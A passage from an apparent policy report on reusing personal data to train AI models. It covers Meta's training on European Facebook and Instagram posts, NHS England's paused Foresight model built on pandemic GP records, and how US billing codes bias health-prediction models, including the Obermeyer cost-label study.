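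The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. It argued that Meta was doing this by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set. The court held that combining means linking data about the same person, which Meta was not trying to do.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing. The ruling is final in the interim proceedings, but heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring full proceedings.

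### The compatibility test applied to an old post

None of this settled whether training was compatible with the purpose for which people had posted. The association's challenge did not focus on purpose limitation, so the court hardly discussed it. The EDPB left Article 6(4) out of its opinion but said that it may be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies. Meta gave the DPC an updated compatibility assessment, but the regulator's statement does not describe Meta's reasoning.

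Suppose a woman wrote a public Facebook post in 2012 wishing a friend a quick recovery from an operation. She had a few dozen readers in mind. If she had limited the post to friends, Meta would not have used it to train its language models.

Meta can argue that the two purposes are linked, since it built its assistant into Facebook and Instagram and can describe the training as an improvement to the service users joined. Hamburg's data protection commissioner made a distinction that counts against this argument: some AI merely improves an existing service, but Meta was developing a model that works independently and is available to everyone. Helping strangers draft emails, for example, has little to do with showing a user's post to friends.

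Context also counts against Meta. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats what the person reasonably expected when the processing began as a key factor. In 2012 she could not have expected the new use, and the Cologne court found the same for everything posted before June 2024. However, she did give the post to Meta directly, so the company could contact her about the new use, and the ICO thinks compatibility may be easier to establish in such a direct relationship.

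A post about a friend's health contains information about someone who did not write the post, may never have seen it and cannot withdraw it. Meta was training on posts like this as well as on posts that raise no such concern, such as those about the weather. The Cologne court was certain that the dataset would include sensitive data.

Meta's position is strongest on consequences. One sentence among a huge number will have almost no effect on the model, and a detail that occurs only once is unlikely to reappear in its answers, so the friend will probably never notice any difference. The risk is greater for someone who is described in many posts, and if the model does reproduce personal details, any of its users may see them. The court left out harms from later uses of the model, such as disinformation, because it could not yet foresee them.

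Meta's safeguards were the objection form, de-identification, and filters on the training data and the model's output. De-identification did not make the data anonymous, as both sides agreed. The objection form would help the woman if she read the notice, but it would not help the friend.

Compatibility looks doubtful for old posts, especially those about other people. If Meta failed the compatibility test, it would need consent or a specific law, even if it had a strong legitimate interest. A regulator that gave most weight to the small effect on each person could reasonably find the training compatible.

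Meta may not need the test for recent posts. If it tells users before they post that training is one of its purposes, it can say that it collected the posts for training from the start. European law then gives users less protection against a change of purpose, much as a broader privacy policy would have helped OkCupid in the United States. Meta would still need a legal basis and would have to describe the purpose precisely enough.

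### How specific a purpose "training a model" is

Regulators disagree somewhat over how precisely a developer must describe its purpose. In its consultation, the ICO said that a developer who gives its purpose as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to explain what it is doing with the data. Without a clearer purpose, the developer can't show why it needs particular kinds of data or how it passes the balancing test. The ICO also treats collecting web data, developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, each needing its own description. A developer that reuses the same dataset to train a second model has to check again whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

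According to France's regulator, the CNIL, if a developer knows what its system will be used for, the purpose of development follows from that use. For example, an organisation might collect photos of trains with people on board to train software that measures passenger numbers. The CNIL considers this purpose specific enough, although development and deployment still need separate legal assessments.

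Developers of general-purpose models do not know all the future uses of their models, so the CNIL asks them to state the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. It accepts a description of a large language model that can answer questions, write emails and computer code, translate, summarise, and classify text, but not "development of a generative AI model", which lists no capabilities. The CNIL also recommends that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design.

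The description Meta gave the Cologne court would probably be specific enough for the CNIL. But the consumer association's application referred to the development and improvement of AI systems, which almost exactly matches one of the CNIL's examples of a purpose that is too vague. Companies can fix this vagueness by adding a sentence or two. The CNIL's example of an acceptable purpose gives users more information, but it rules out few uses because it covers most of what people do with a language model.

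Developers can fairly reply that a language model's purposes really are broad. A model learns grammar, facts and style from the same text, and developers cannot trace its abilities to translate and to summarise to separate sets of posts. A developer that had to predict every application would either write a list too long for people to read or give up on general-purpose models. The ICO concedes that purposes are harder to define at the start of development, and the EDPB asks only for "a certain degree of detail" about the model, its expected functions and whatever the developer already knows about its deployment. Regulators can still assess each application when somebody builds it, because its use is then concrete and its risks are identifiable.

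Privacy groups reasonably reply that by then the posts are already in the model. According to Agence Europe, noyb complained in 2024 that the plan let Meta take data from anywhere, use them "for any purpose" and share them with the whole world. That was an exaggeration, since Meta had excluded private messages, but the point about purpose holds. If a purpose can include almost anything, almost any later use is compatible with it. The rule is meant to let people judge a use before it happens, and someone deciding whether to object cannot weigh uses that the developer has not thought of.

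The privacy groups interpret the purpose limitation principle more convincingly, but the developers describe the technology more accurately. The CNIL's approach is a workable compromise for telling people what a model can do, but it does much less to limit what happens to the model afterwards. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to apply the purpose limit to the model itself.

### Consent or an opt-out

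noyb wanted Meta to ask users for consent rather than rely on legitimate interests. In 2023, the EU's highest court had rejected Meta's reliance on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. It also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. That reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to training AI on a post from 2012. An opt-out also includes everyone who missed the notice.

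Meta's best reply is that requiring consent would not protect the people who most need protection. The woman could agree to the use of her post, but her friend would still have no say. Meta also argues that a model trained without European posts would serve Europeans badly because its training data would contain too little of their languages and culture. Meta pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. The Cologne court thought scraping would intrude more on people's rights than Meta's plan because scraping would lack Meta's safeguards. The comparison with scraping is fair, but it does not show that an opt-out is better than asking for consent.

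### What the pause changed

The pause delayed training by eleven months. In that time Meta made its objection form easier to use, gave people longer notice, added de-identification and filters, and rewrote its risk assessments. It kept the form open for more than a year. The DPC credits its own engagement for these changes, and the timing supports that claim. Users who wanted to keep their posts out had a much better chance of doing so in May 2025 than in June 2024, when the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) urged them to object within weeks.

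After the pause, Meta still relied on legitimate interests and used people's posts, going back to the day they opened their accounts, unless they objected. The DPC did not find a breach or issue an order, so there was no ruling that another company would have to follow.

Meta withdrew its first announcement within days, but the Cologne court still ruled that users should have expected the training from the start date given there. A user who heard in June 2024 that Meta had dropped the plan and kept posting was therefore in a weaker position than before. Hamburg's commissioner preferred 27 May 2025, when training actually began, which seems fairer to people who trusted the pause.

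The same regulator, the DPC, took a more formal approach to X. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train its Grok models (*Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2025). An inquiry can end in a decision and a penalty. Talks with a company before it starts training can prevent some harm but leave outsiders little to examine.

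### Disputes in 2026

*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) explains how Europeans could still object to this use of their posts in October 2026. Instagram users in the UK and EU reported that they had filled in a form asking for their reasons and that Meta had approved their objections. Cole, whose accounts are based in the United States, could see the option when connecting through London and then Belgium, but got an error message after selecting it. Cole also makes the common mistake of writing that the GDPR requires explicit consent, which would make an objection form unnecessary.

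Cole was writing because Meta had changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from connected websites to "train" its products, among other things. After artists and small businesses protested, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. According to Cole, the revised wording still gave Meta plenty of room to use the content for product development. Removing "train" may change very little, because a developer can train a model under a permission to "develop" or "improve" a product.

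In the United States, where Facebook and Instagram users have no general right to object, some have sued Meta under the Illinois biometric law that OkCupid's users also tried. Their proposed class action accuses Meta of using facial data from their pictures to train AI models. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta asked a federal judge to dismiss the case in November 2026. Meta argues that the law exempts it because it has a financial services subsidiary, and that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos, which few users could do without access to Meta's training records.

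## England's pandemic GP records and the Foresight model

England's health service collected family doctors' records for a narrow purpose, the response to COVID-19. Researchers later used them to train Foresight, a model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Doctors' leaders said they had not known about the project, and NHS England, which runs the health service, paused it within a month of its public launch.

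### The pandemic GP dataset

General practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, record diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as codes. GPs are the data controllers for their patients' records, so anyone who wants GP data from the whole country normally needs thousands of practices to cooperate.

In 2020 the government set up a national collection of GP data under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions. These were legal instructions from a minister requiring the NHS's data body, now part of NHS England, to collect and analyse information. A separate notice specified what GP practices had to provide. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, the dataset holds the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out. NHS England was still adding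 to it in July 2025.

Researchers could use the data only for COVID-19 purposes. NHS England also told the public that a Profession Advisory Group would carry out an additional review of any application involving GP data. The group's members come from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). NHS England's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, also takes part.

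The health service had been preparing a permanent collection of GP records for planning and research, and medConfidential describes the pandemic dataset as a hurried version of it. The permanent programme launched in 2021 and collapsed within weeks, after large numbers of patients opted out, but the pandemic collection continued. England therefore had a national GP dataset that patients had accepted, or at least not resisted, as an emergency measure, and no agreed way to use it for anything else.

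### One approval for many studies

Early in the pandemic, the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre applied to use NHS data to study heart disease and COVID-19. The centre is part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charitable company that promotes research on health data. The project grew into a consortium called COVID-IMPACT-UK, with sixteen universities as data controllers. NHS England's public register shows that the consortium received 49 linked datasets.

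The Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 12 June list 21 earlier discussions of the application, 18 of them in 2020 and 2021. The Profession Advisory Group considered it twice, in June 2020 and July 2021.

These reviews covered the project as a whole. Researchers applied to run individual studies within it to an Approvals and Oversight Board at the Data Science Centre, which took about a month on average to decide. The centre then published the study's title and a summary on its website. medConfidential says more than 100 studies went through this process without going to NHS England's advisers, and accepts that the arrangement was reasonable in the emergency of 2020.

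Foresight, one of these studies, began in 2023, about two years after the Profession Advisory Group had last looked at the umbrella project. That project's title covered both the effect of health conditions on COVID-19 and the effect of COVID-19 on health conditions, which was broad enough to include Foresight. Because the pandemic disrupted nearly all medical care, it had some effect on most conditions, and a study of almost any disease could be made to fit the title.

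### How Foresight learns from patient histories

The first Foresight was trained on the hospital records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London, according to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). *Foresight* (2022), the paper describing the model, reports tests on physical and mental health records, and a separate test in which five clinicians invented patients and judged the outcomes. Much of a hospital record is free text, as the paper notes, while the national version was trained on codes.

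Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. Suppose a record shows a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, then a prescription for metformin, then a hospital admission. During training, the model takes the diagnosis and prescription as input and gives every event in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The label is the admission that followed. As with text, nobody has to add the label by hand, but the model also learns any errors staff made in the codes.

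The trained model can forecast further ahead by adding a predicted event to the patient's history and then predicting the one after that. Researchers can test it on patients left out of its training data by giving it the early part of each history and comparing its forecast with the rest.

The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, describes a vocabulary of about 40,000 codes for diagnoses, operations, medications and other events, and training data of 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The launch publicity cited 57 million people, and medConfidential's later posts refer to 55 million. By any of these figures, the data covered most of England's population.

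The team trained Foresight in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. The system had no suitable cluster of graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, so the team set up the first one with support from Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks. According to the slides, industry partners could not see the data or the model and had no influence on the research questions.

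### The launch and the pause

The researchers publicised the project on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) described the records as data "from which personal information has been stripped away" and suggested that earlier treatment based on the model's predictions might save lives. Two cabinet ministers gave supportive quotes.

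Eight days later, on 15 May, the project came up at the Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England on requests for patient data and includes independent members and NHS England staff. According to the minutes (Advisory Group for Data, 2025), members heard that this use of data was "novel" and that other researchers might want to do something similar. NHS England was already examining which data the project had used and how it should govern such projects. This was sensible, but the research had been under way for about two years.

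The joint GP computing committee of the BMA and the RCGP complained to NHS England. The committee had not known that anyone was training an AI model on GP data collected for COVID-19 research, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It asked NHS England to stop processing the data while the facts were established, and to refer itself to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

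David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee for England, said people should be able to talk to their doctor without fearing that their records would reach AI models without "the full range of safeguards". Wrigley also wanted NHS England's assurances in writing, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The RCGP (2025) was more favourable to AI. Its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, thought the technology could improve care and reduce GPs' workload, but only if patients trusted the health service with their records.

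NHS England agreed to the pause and said its data protection officer, an internal adviser on data protection law, would review the project and recommend whether to do anything more. It also defended what had happened, pointing out that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement under which the researchers worked.

That defence is accurate about the agreement. But the group reviewed the agreement before Foresight existed, so its members could not have known they were approving the use of GP records to train a general predictive model. They agreed to a programme of COVID-19 research, and the consortium later decided that Foresight was part of that programme.

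The doctors had no formal power to stop the project, but NHS England had practical reasons to listen to them. GPs control the original records. Pulse also reported that NHS England had written to practices the month before about its plan to open the OpenSAFELY research platform to studies unrelated to COVID-19. A public dispute over Foresight would have made that plan harder to carry out.

### Eight pending studies

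By the advisory group's next update, on 5 June, NHS England had told the consortium that it could not start any new projects under the agreement. According to the *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day, the consortium was still reviewing a final set of studies. A week later, NHS England brought these eight studies to the group and asked only whether each should go ahead. It supplied selected documents rather than the full application.

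The advisers supported four of the studies, which covered cancer screening for people with severe mental illness; care for an irregular heartbeat; stroke and dementia; and heart attacks in frail people or people with kidney disease. They had some doubt about the screening study, because COVID-19 might have been a secondary aim, but decided it was within scope.

The group did not support the other four projects. Most members thought COVID-19 was not central enough to a study of emergency visits for dental problems or to one on prescriptions for stroke survivors. A project to simulate the detection and treatment of aortic disease had added COVID-19 to a wider piece of research. The purpose of the last study, on hospital and ambulance use in the final year of life, was too broad. Nobody suggested these were bad research questions, and the group noted that the aortic project could be important.

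The advisers also asked whether any of the eight would use AI. Several proposed to develop models, and the group wanted applicants to make this clear and consider any commercial interest. It advised the data controllers to find out what the models would be used for after the projects ended. Someone might have asked the same questions about Foresight in 2023.

The consortium revised two of the rejected proposals, on dental problems and the last year of life. On 23 October, according to their *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the advisers agreed that COVID-19 was now sufficiently central to both and were willing to look at the other two again. The revisions may have changed what the researchers studied, or mainly how they described it. The advisers considered this and concluded that both studies would still bring enough benefit to justify using the data.

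The group's review is limited because it only advises NHS England, which makes the decision, and the advice has no effect unless someone follows it up. At its June meeting, the group found that NHS England had renewed a consultancy's access to data even though the firm had not dealt with several points that reviewers had raised in January 2023. The October discussion also had only two independent members, one fewer than the group's rules require, and went ahead under a clause for exceptional circumstances.

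### How medConfidential's complaint compares with the minutes

medConfidential wrote to the regulator on 6 July 2025. Its main charge was that NHS England had promised independent review of projects that use GP data, and that Foresight never had one. The minutes support this. medConfidential searched the published minutes for the umbrella project and found no mention of an AI model before the launch, and the 15 May update reads like an introduction to something new. The group also complained that nobody had asked the profession about the eight pending studies. The June minutes list no consultation of the Profession Advisory Group after July 2021.

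Other claims are wrong or go beyond the evidence. medConfidential wrote that the advisers refused to support most of the pending studies, but they refused four of eight. It also said HDR UK had already approved these studies, but according to the 5 June minutes the consortium was still reviewing them. Even so, half is a high refusal rate for proposals that had reached the end of the consortium's process, and it suggests that the consortium and NHS England's advisers understood "COVID-19 research" differently.

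medConfidential believes that NHS England withdrew the consortium's power to approve studies because people had started asking questions about Foresight. This is plausible, but the minutes state only that NHS England had "already" told the team, with no date or reason. They also contain nothing to support the accusation that HDR UK deceived NHS England. A consortium that sincerely took a broad view of its permission would have left much the same records.

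The complaint also argues that the consortium had no right to approve studies itself, because the project's register entry rules out sub-licensing, which means passing on permission to use the data. HDR UK could answer that nobody passed on permission, because the researchers came from universities that were already data controllers under the agreement. University College London and King's College London, where the Foresight team worked, are both listed as controllers.

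The project's restriction to COVID-19 research was public from the start, though someone who read only the announcement could easily have missed it. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May, the day after the launch, that the model was limited to COVID-19 research for the time being, and the researchers included the same restriction in a footnote to their slides. medConfidential's later post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, nevertheless claims that the restriction was barely mentioned until after the scandal broke.

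### Whether Foresight was COVID-19 research

The researchers argue that they used the model to predict outcomes related to the pandemic, including indirect ones such as illness that doctors missed or treated late because hospitals were under pressure. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* likewise describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. Predicting indirect effects requires data on how diseases normally develop, which is a reason to train the model on people's whole medical histories and not just on their COVID-19 infections.

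There is also a good scientific argument for using the whole population. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 15 of the 1.5 million patients in the first Foresight's data, too few to learn much from. Among 57 million people, there would be about 570. The same applies to small ethnic groups and unusual combinations of illnesses. The researchers hoped this coverage would also help the NHS find and reduce health inequalities.

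Members of the public helped the consortium review and approve the project, and one of them was quoted in the announcement. Their involvement is valuable, but a few volunteers chosen by the Data Science Centre cannot consent for everyone in the dataset, and their approval was not a substitute for the review that NHS England had promised GPs.

The researchers, however, described Foresight as a general-purpose tool. The announcement gave heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses as examples of what it might predict. The poster lists applications including forecasting demand for services, identifying patients at high risk, and estimating what a clinical trial would find without running one. None of these depends on COVID-19. A model that can predict any of 40,000 events will be just as useful for diabetes or cancer, whatever outcomes its developers test first.

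The advisory group never assessed Foresight, so nobody knows what it would have decided. But its reasons for rejecting the aortic study seem to apply, because COVID-19 was only part of what the Foresight project aimed to study. The group might well have approved a narrower proposal to train a model for pandemic outcomes and delete it afterwards. On the published evidence, the COVID-19 purpose explains the first tests of Foresight better than the decision to build it.

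Foresight also fits Koops's account of function creep, in which small steps add up to a change that nobody put forward for discussion. A patient told a GP about a symptom to get treatment. The GP recorded the symptom as a code, which went into an emergency dataset. The dataset went to a consortium studying heart disease and COVID-19, and the consortium let one of its teams train a general model on it. Each step had some form of approval, and the researchers publicly announced the last one.

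Researchers can change a study's purpose openly, as happened with another pandemic study. A team at Liverpool and Oxford had permission to study COVID-19 patients and wanted to cover other outbreaks too. The advisory group declined to support their application in March 2025, partly because the information for patients was unclear. Two of the group's members then went through the study's website with the team and suggested changes. By 12 June NHS England had approved an extension to all outbreaks and threats of public health importance, and the group supported it.

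### Whether the records were personal data

Before giving researchers access, NHS England replaced each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code. Peter Kyle, then science minister, called the result "secure and anonymised data". NHS England and the researchers mostly called it "de-identified", a term that has no fixed legal meaning and can cover both pseudonymised and anonymised data.

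medConfidential argues that the records were only pseudonymised and gives the example of a woman with three or more children. Her name has gone, but the dates on which she gave birth remain, and that combination is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knows her children's birthdays could therefore pick out her record. All her other diagnoses are linked to the same code, so they would be exposed too.

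According to medConfidential, NHS England maintained that the project involved no personal data, because the data was pseudonymised and contracts bind the researchers. This argument has some merit, since researchers inside the secure environment are not supposed to look for individuals and cannot take records out or freely bring in outside data. The EU court's ruling in the Deloitte case might also support the view that the data is not personal for the researchers. But the ruling does not bind British courts, and it would not help NHS England, which gave out the codes and holds the original records.

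Under the ICO's guidance, pseudonymised data are still personal data. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that by 2026 NHS England, HDR UK, the researchers and the ICO all agreed that the Foresight records were personal data. If so, the ministers and researchers who launched the project gave the public the wrong impression.

Large models can memorise parts of their training data, and according to medConfidential, the researchers had not worked out how to show that Foresight contained no personal data. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, said that the richness that makes health data valuable for AI also makes them "incredibly hard to anonymize", and recommended keeping such models under strict NHS control. Foresight is under such control, since it has never left the secure environment.

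Patients had little chance to keep their records out of Foresight. Those who had told their GP not to share data were excluded from the pandemic GP dataset, but their hospital visits and vaccinations could still reach the model through other datasets. The National Data Opt-Out covers research and planning more generally, but NHS England did not apply it to pandemic research. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate in an emergency. But if Foresight was not really pandemic research, the exemption had no good basis. If a patient opts out now, their data can only be removed from the finished model by training it again.

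Treating the records as personal data would not have ruled Foresight out. The UK GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, favours research in the same way as the EU version, and a general model built by university researchers could probably qualify. The stricter limit, to COVID-19 purposes, came from the Directions, which a minister can replace, and from the agreement with the consortium.

### The regulator, the preprint and the new Direction

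The ICO was already investigating a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own. The ICO's report does not seem to be public, and the fullest account of its findings comes from medConfidential, which is unhappy with them. By that account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions about access. The ICO accepted this and concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller. It also accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules.

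medConfidential thinks the regulator was too trusting, because the ICO relied on NHS England and NHS England relied on HDR UK. It has a point about who made the decisions, since the consortium's own board chose which studies to admit. But a body that helps to select projects is not necessarily a controller in law, and without the report nobody outside can check the ICO's reasoning.

Foresight is still paused, according to NHS England's page about it. The group medConfidential says that the team has never submitted the project to the advisory group for approval, and that HDR UK has asked NHS England for permission to move the work to a smaller secure environment in Wales.

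In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the national model, Foresight-E. In a passage quoted by medConfidential, they say they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure how well these predicted COVID-19 outcomes. Staff release results only after checking them for information that could identify patients, and NHS England paused the researchers' access before they had asked to take any results out. The preprint therefore contains no figures for the model's accuracy.

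This leaves the public unable to judge how useful Foresight is. medConfidential considers the claims made at the launch baseless, though the announcement mostly described what the model could do in future. NHS England's case study went further, claiming that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery", but NHS England has published no evidence for this. The preprint says that the model would need rigorous evaluation in real clinical settings before regulators could approve it.

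If Foresight works, the pause deprives patients of whatever benefit earlier warnings might have brought. It also prevents the researchers from publishing results they had already calculated. NHS England could reduce these losses without restarting the project by letting its staff check and release the existing accuracy figures, which would also help the advisory group decide whether further work is worthwhile.

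The secure environment let NHS England halt Foresight by closing off access, and NHS England still holds both the data and the model. Clarifai, by contrast, kept OkCupid's photos for years because it had its own copy. But the environment did nothing to prevent the training. It controls who can get in and what can leave, while somebody else has to decide which uses are allowed.

In February 2026 a new government Direction opened the pandemic GP dataset to studies whose participants have agreed to the use of their health records, such as UK Biobank. medConfidential regards this as the formal end of the COVID-only promise. The case for the change is fairly strong, because these volunteers had consented to share their records and researchers had struggled to obtain them. But that case would not cover Foresight, since most of the people in its data had never joined a study. GPs had also supplied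 the records on the understanding that they were for COVID-19, and the government widened that purpose six years later.

The old limit still applies to other pandemic data. During the pandemic, NHS England also compiled a dataset of patients' ethnicity that is more reliable than most NHS ethnicity records. The Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 4 June record that NHS England can use it only for COVID-19 unless it collects the data again under a new legal basis. The advisers were disappointed and suggested that NHS England look for a way to collect ethnicity data of the same quality for other purposes.

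## Medical billing records used to predict health

Foresight learned from codes that family doctors entered mainly to keep track of patients' care. In the United States, many diagnosis codes also determine payments. Developers have trained models on these codes for years, at first to predict which patients would cost the most and more recently to predict whole medical histories. The reasons for entering a code affect what such a model learns, which can disadvantage patients who receive too little care.

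### Why staff enter a diagnosis code

Clinicians and billing staff choose diagnosis codes from a standard list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in which E11 means type 2 diabetes. Payment is the best-measured influence on their choices. Through Medicare Advantage, the US public insurance programme Medicare, which mainly serves older people, pays private insurers to cover members who prefer a private plan. An insurer receives more for a member with a higher risk score, which depends partly on recorded diagnoses. Recording an additional or more severe diagnosis can therefore raise the insurer's income even if the member's care stays the same.

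Private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare, which pays for most services separately and gives doctors less reason to list every condition. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, calls this coding intensity. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of the extra spending occurs because people who cost less than their risk scores predict tend to join private plans, which raises payments by about 11% (MedPAC, 2026).

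Coding accounts for most of the rest. Health Capital Consultants' *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope* reports that it makes members' risk scores about 10% higher than they would be in traditional Medicare. Medicare deducts 5.9% to compensate, which leaves the scores about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. For a developer who trains a model on the diagnoses, the 10% is the relevant figure, because the deduction lowers the payment without changing the codes.

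Insurers dispute these estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by Medicare officials that puts coding intensity at only 1.5–2%. The extra codes may also be accurate. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, describes upcoding as recording more diagnoses than is normal in traditional Medicare, where doctors may leave out conditions that a patient really has. The estimates therefore show that Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare record similar people differently, but not which records are more accurate.

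Staff also enter codes to document that they did something, in case a manager or auditor asks, and such codes may reveal little about the patient. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had the coded records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England, including reviews of their medication. Medication changed within three months in 30.8% of cases where the code recorded a problem and 30.2% of cases where it recorded none. Some problems call for advice rather than a new prescription, but the researchers concluded that they could not tell from codes alone whether a patient had a medication problem, so they asked an experienced clinician to assess patients one by one.

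Clinical habits have similar effects. A doctor may enter the code for a disease when ordering a test to rule it out. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, therefore counted some diseases only if the code appeared at two separate visits. They also suspected that doctors record some joint pain as osteoarthritis before finding the real cause.

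### Missing diagnoses, changed codes and unrecorded race

A disease enters the record only after a clinician diagnoses it, so people who get less care can look healthier than they are. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect in a model called Delphi-2M. Its training records came from several sources, and hospital data were missing for some people and periods. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital record than in people without one. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be more ill. The paper attributes another part to the missing data, so the error is at most tenfold.

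Changes to codes and formulas can look like changes in health. Medicare recently phased in a new formula for risk scores, V28, over three years. MedPAC estimates that the new formula cut coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years, according to Health Capital Consultants. Analysts told Healthcare Dive that payments to private plans fell relative to traditional Medicare without affecting benefits. A developer who used the risk score to measure illness would have seen plan members appear to become healthier when only the formula had changed.

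Code sets also differ between countries. Sun, Yao and colleagues combined insurance records from Taiwan with American patient records in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025). A drug such as paracetamol might have one code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese data. Without a conversion, their model would have treated the Taiwanese codes as hundreds of different drugs. The team used official conversion tables where it could. For many of the remaining codes, it used a language model and kept only the matches that the model rated as medium or high confidence.

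Records of race and ethnicity are often missing or vague. Cosmos, a database run by the American health software company Epic, holds about 300 million patient records. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% of them give no race and 20.3% no ethnicity. Among US patients whose race is recorded, 12.6% are listed as "Other", compared with 2.2% of people in the census. Many of these patients probably gave the census a more specific answer. The figures do not show how often staff record the wrong race, which researchers could learn only by asking patients. Missing data also limits any test for racial bias, because developers can compare only patients whose race is recorded.

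### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of this problem. It examines a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans a year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

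The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending the next year. It also used age and sex but excluded race. The developers used spending as a proxy label for the need for care. This was reasonable in some ways, since sicker people generally cost more to treat and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

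Researchers outside a company can seldom see how such a product works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients scoring above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

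At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of conditions depends on diagnosis codes, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, so differences in how doctors had coded the two groups could not fully explain the gap.

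The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. The bias arose because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

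The study could not establish exactly why. Insurance does not pay for a day off work or a lift to the clinic, and Black Americans have historical reasons to distrust the health system. Some doctors may also treat Black patients differently. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Anna and Carol each have four chronic conditions, and proper care costs $3,000 a year for each condition. Anna gets all of this care, which costs $12,000. Carol cannot take time off work for every appointment, so she gets only 70% of it, which costs $8,400. Their hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000.

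A model that predicts both patients' costs perfectly will select Anna and reject Carol. To qualify, Carol would need a fifth condition, which would raise her costs to $10,500. The model's cost predictions are correct, so testing their accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions instead, Anna and Carol would tie. The difference of one condition is invented, but it matches the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the programme's threshold.

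### What changed when the researchers changed the label

The researchers first estimated how many Black patients would qualify if Black and white patients had to be equally ill at the threshold. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but it comes from the simulation rather than a working algorithm.

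In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the choice of label. Using the same data and method, they trained one model to predict total costs, another to predict avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and a third to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table gives the results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

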